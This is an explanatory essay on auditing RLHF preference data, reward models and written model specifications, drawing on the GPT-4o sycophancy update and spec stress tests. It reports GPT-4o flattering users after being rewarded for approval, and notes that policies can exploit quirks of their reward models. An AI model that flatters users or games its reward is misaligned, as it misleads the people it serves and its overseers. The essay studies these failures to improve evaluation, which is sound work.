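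In a comment in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, says it is risky to use thumbs-up data at all. That may go too far, since a thumbs-down often identifies a real failure. But even better feedback could achieve only a limited amount. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, that one default personality can't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Pooling their clicks raises the same problem as pooling labels from annotators who apply different criteria.

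### Four combinations

The table sets out the possible combinations of data and reward model. "Faithful" means that the reward model's scores reflect the labels.

| Data | Reward model | Closest documented case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | No clear case | – |
| Sound | Unfaithful | The Gemma and Llama reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on the same pairs | The base models' leanings survived |
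| Flawed | Faithful | The GPT-4o update | Rewarding user approval probably encouraged flattery |
| Flawed | Unfaithful | HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant's reward model | Many labels are arbitrary, and the model contradicts about a quarter of all labels |

Only the last row is a close fit. Christian and colleagues used the same data for both models but did not check that the labels were sound. It is also debatable whether a reward model is unfaithful when it prefers "love" to "freedom" and no label contradicts that preference. OpenAI has not reported how accurately GPT-4o's new signal reproduced users' clicks or how much the signal contributed on its own.

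The empty row is unsurprising, because no large preference dataset has the known correct labels needed to show that it is sound. Such a combination would not guarantee a good policy either, because a policy can still exploit quirks of its reward model, and the developer can combine good signals badly.

### Testing only the final model

One objection is that users only ever meet the finished policy, so developers should test that and not worry about how it came about. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* lends this some support. In a preference dataset, somebody else has already written the responses, so an audit can't show how often the policy itself would refuse, ask for clarification or put one principle before another. The paper gives a limit on how misleading such an audit can be:

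|risk on the policy's responses − risk on the dataset's responses| ≤ 2 × L × TV

Risk here is the average loss, L is the largest possible loss on a response, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of responses. Suppose the policy asks for clarification 30% of the time, the dataset's responses do so 5% of the time, and the two are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.25. If a bad response counts as 1 and a good one as 0, the rates of bad responses can differ by up to 25 percentage points. (The printed formula allows 50, but half the bound is enough when the loss is never negative.)

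Developers therefore need to test what the policy writes. But OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it and still missed the problem. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and most signs from a small user trial were positive. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

A further weakness of the trial was that it could reward the same agreeable answers as the training signal, since OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in such trials.

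A sycophancy test of the final model would probably have caught the problem, and OpenAI has since decided to add one. But developers have to think of a test before they can run it, and reading a sample of highly rated answers might have suggested this one. Developers also can't learn from a test of the final model whether to relabel the data, change the base model or reduce the weight of a signal.

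### Labellers that share the bias

A second objection is that auditors often use language models to find bad labels, and these models may share the reward model's biases. Revel and colleagues themselves warn of circularity when language models assess language models. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that a labeller and a reward model from the same family could inherit the same bias. They also found that the difference between the Llama and Gemma families of language models generally grew with model size, so a larger labeller is not necessarily more neutral.

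Using a labeller from another model family helps only with leanings that the families don't share. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 come from different companies, but when Buyl and colleagues ranked each model's principles for HH-RLHF, supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views tended to be near the top for all three. The crowdworkers' labels gave a different order, and the rankings don't show which order is better.

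People aren't a perfect standard either, as Wu showed by secretly swapping annotators' choices, but auditors still need blind human checks of the pairs that model labellers select. Bhatia and colleagues did a small human check in which two of them reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. If people and models disagree in a consistent direction, one or the other may be biased.

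### Ambiguity in written principles

The third objection is that this discussion is out of date, because developers now rely less on human preference pairs than on AI feedback, written principles and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a response). The shift is fairly clear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as increasingly trained from constitutions and specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the factors in its reward signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec and whether users like the answers.

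It is harder to tell how far the change has gone by 2026, because neither source gives the share of training that still depends on human comparisons. The GPT-4o update went against the change, since OpenAI added a human signal, though it came from users rather than paid annotators.

Written principles don't remove the ambiguity. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* argues that adding more of them can't remove it either, because someone still has to decide which facts matter and which principle comes first. With AI feedback, a language model makes that decision. Anthropic explained, in a description of its method quoted by Buyl and colleagues, that the model uses one principle at a time. In the HH-RLHF pair about persuading a friend of atheism, two of the 21 principles favour each reply and 17 favour neither. If a labeller drew one of the 21 at random, it would have no guidance 81% of the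 time and the remaining draws would split evenly between the two replies, but the resulting label would look as definite as any other.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how often a real specification leaves such gaps. They paired values at random from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. They collected answers from twelve leading models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios.

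The researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three language models as judges. All five models failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they had disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they had disagreed least. Five very different answers are unlikely to all be wrong unless the rules conflict, so the researchers treat these failures as likely faults in the specification. In some scenarios, the instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with restrictions on dangerous information, so both helping and refusing broke a rule.

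The opposite problem occurred when a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed every answer, so the specification offered no basis for preferring the more useful ones. Buyl and colleagues would call this indifference if it occurred in a preference dataset.

Any two judges agreed on only 68–77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged this acceptable because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because the omissions made it less accurate. If these two models labelled preference pairs, they would probably cite the same document to choose opposite responses to this request.

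The researchers designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. The specification also dates from 2025, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the conflicts. Written principles are easier to correct than human labels, since a developer can edit one sentence instead of relabelling thousands of pairs. But if a single labeller misreads that sentence, the error can affect every relevant label in the same direction, and more data won't average it out. A developer who replaces human pairs with principles should still check a sample of the resulting labels and the reward model trained on them.

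### What outsiders can inspect

Outsiders can do both checks on a few research systems. The HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork datasets are public, and so are many reward models, including OpenAssistant's and those Christian and colleagues trained for their experiments. Buyl and colleagues counted more than 240 models trained with HH-RLHF, so the public data matters beyond research. But they limited their study to two safety datasets because so little preference data is open. Public reward models often come without the pretraining data behind them, so an outsider can detect an inherited leaning but may be unable to trace its source.

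Commercial chatbots are much harder to audit. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't include the user feedback or the reward models, so outsiders have to trust its explanation. They can still test the finished model and compare its answers with a published specification, as Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did. Buyl and colleagues want developers to publish measures of discretion alongside their models and datasets. A developer could then show how its annotators and reward model rank conflicting principles without releasing the preference pairs.
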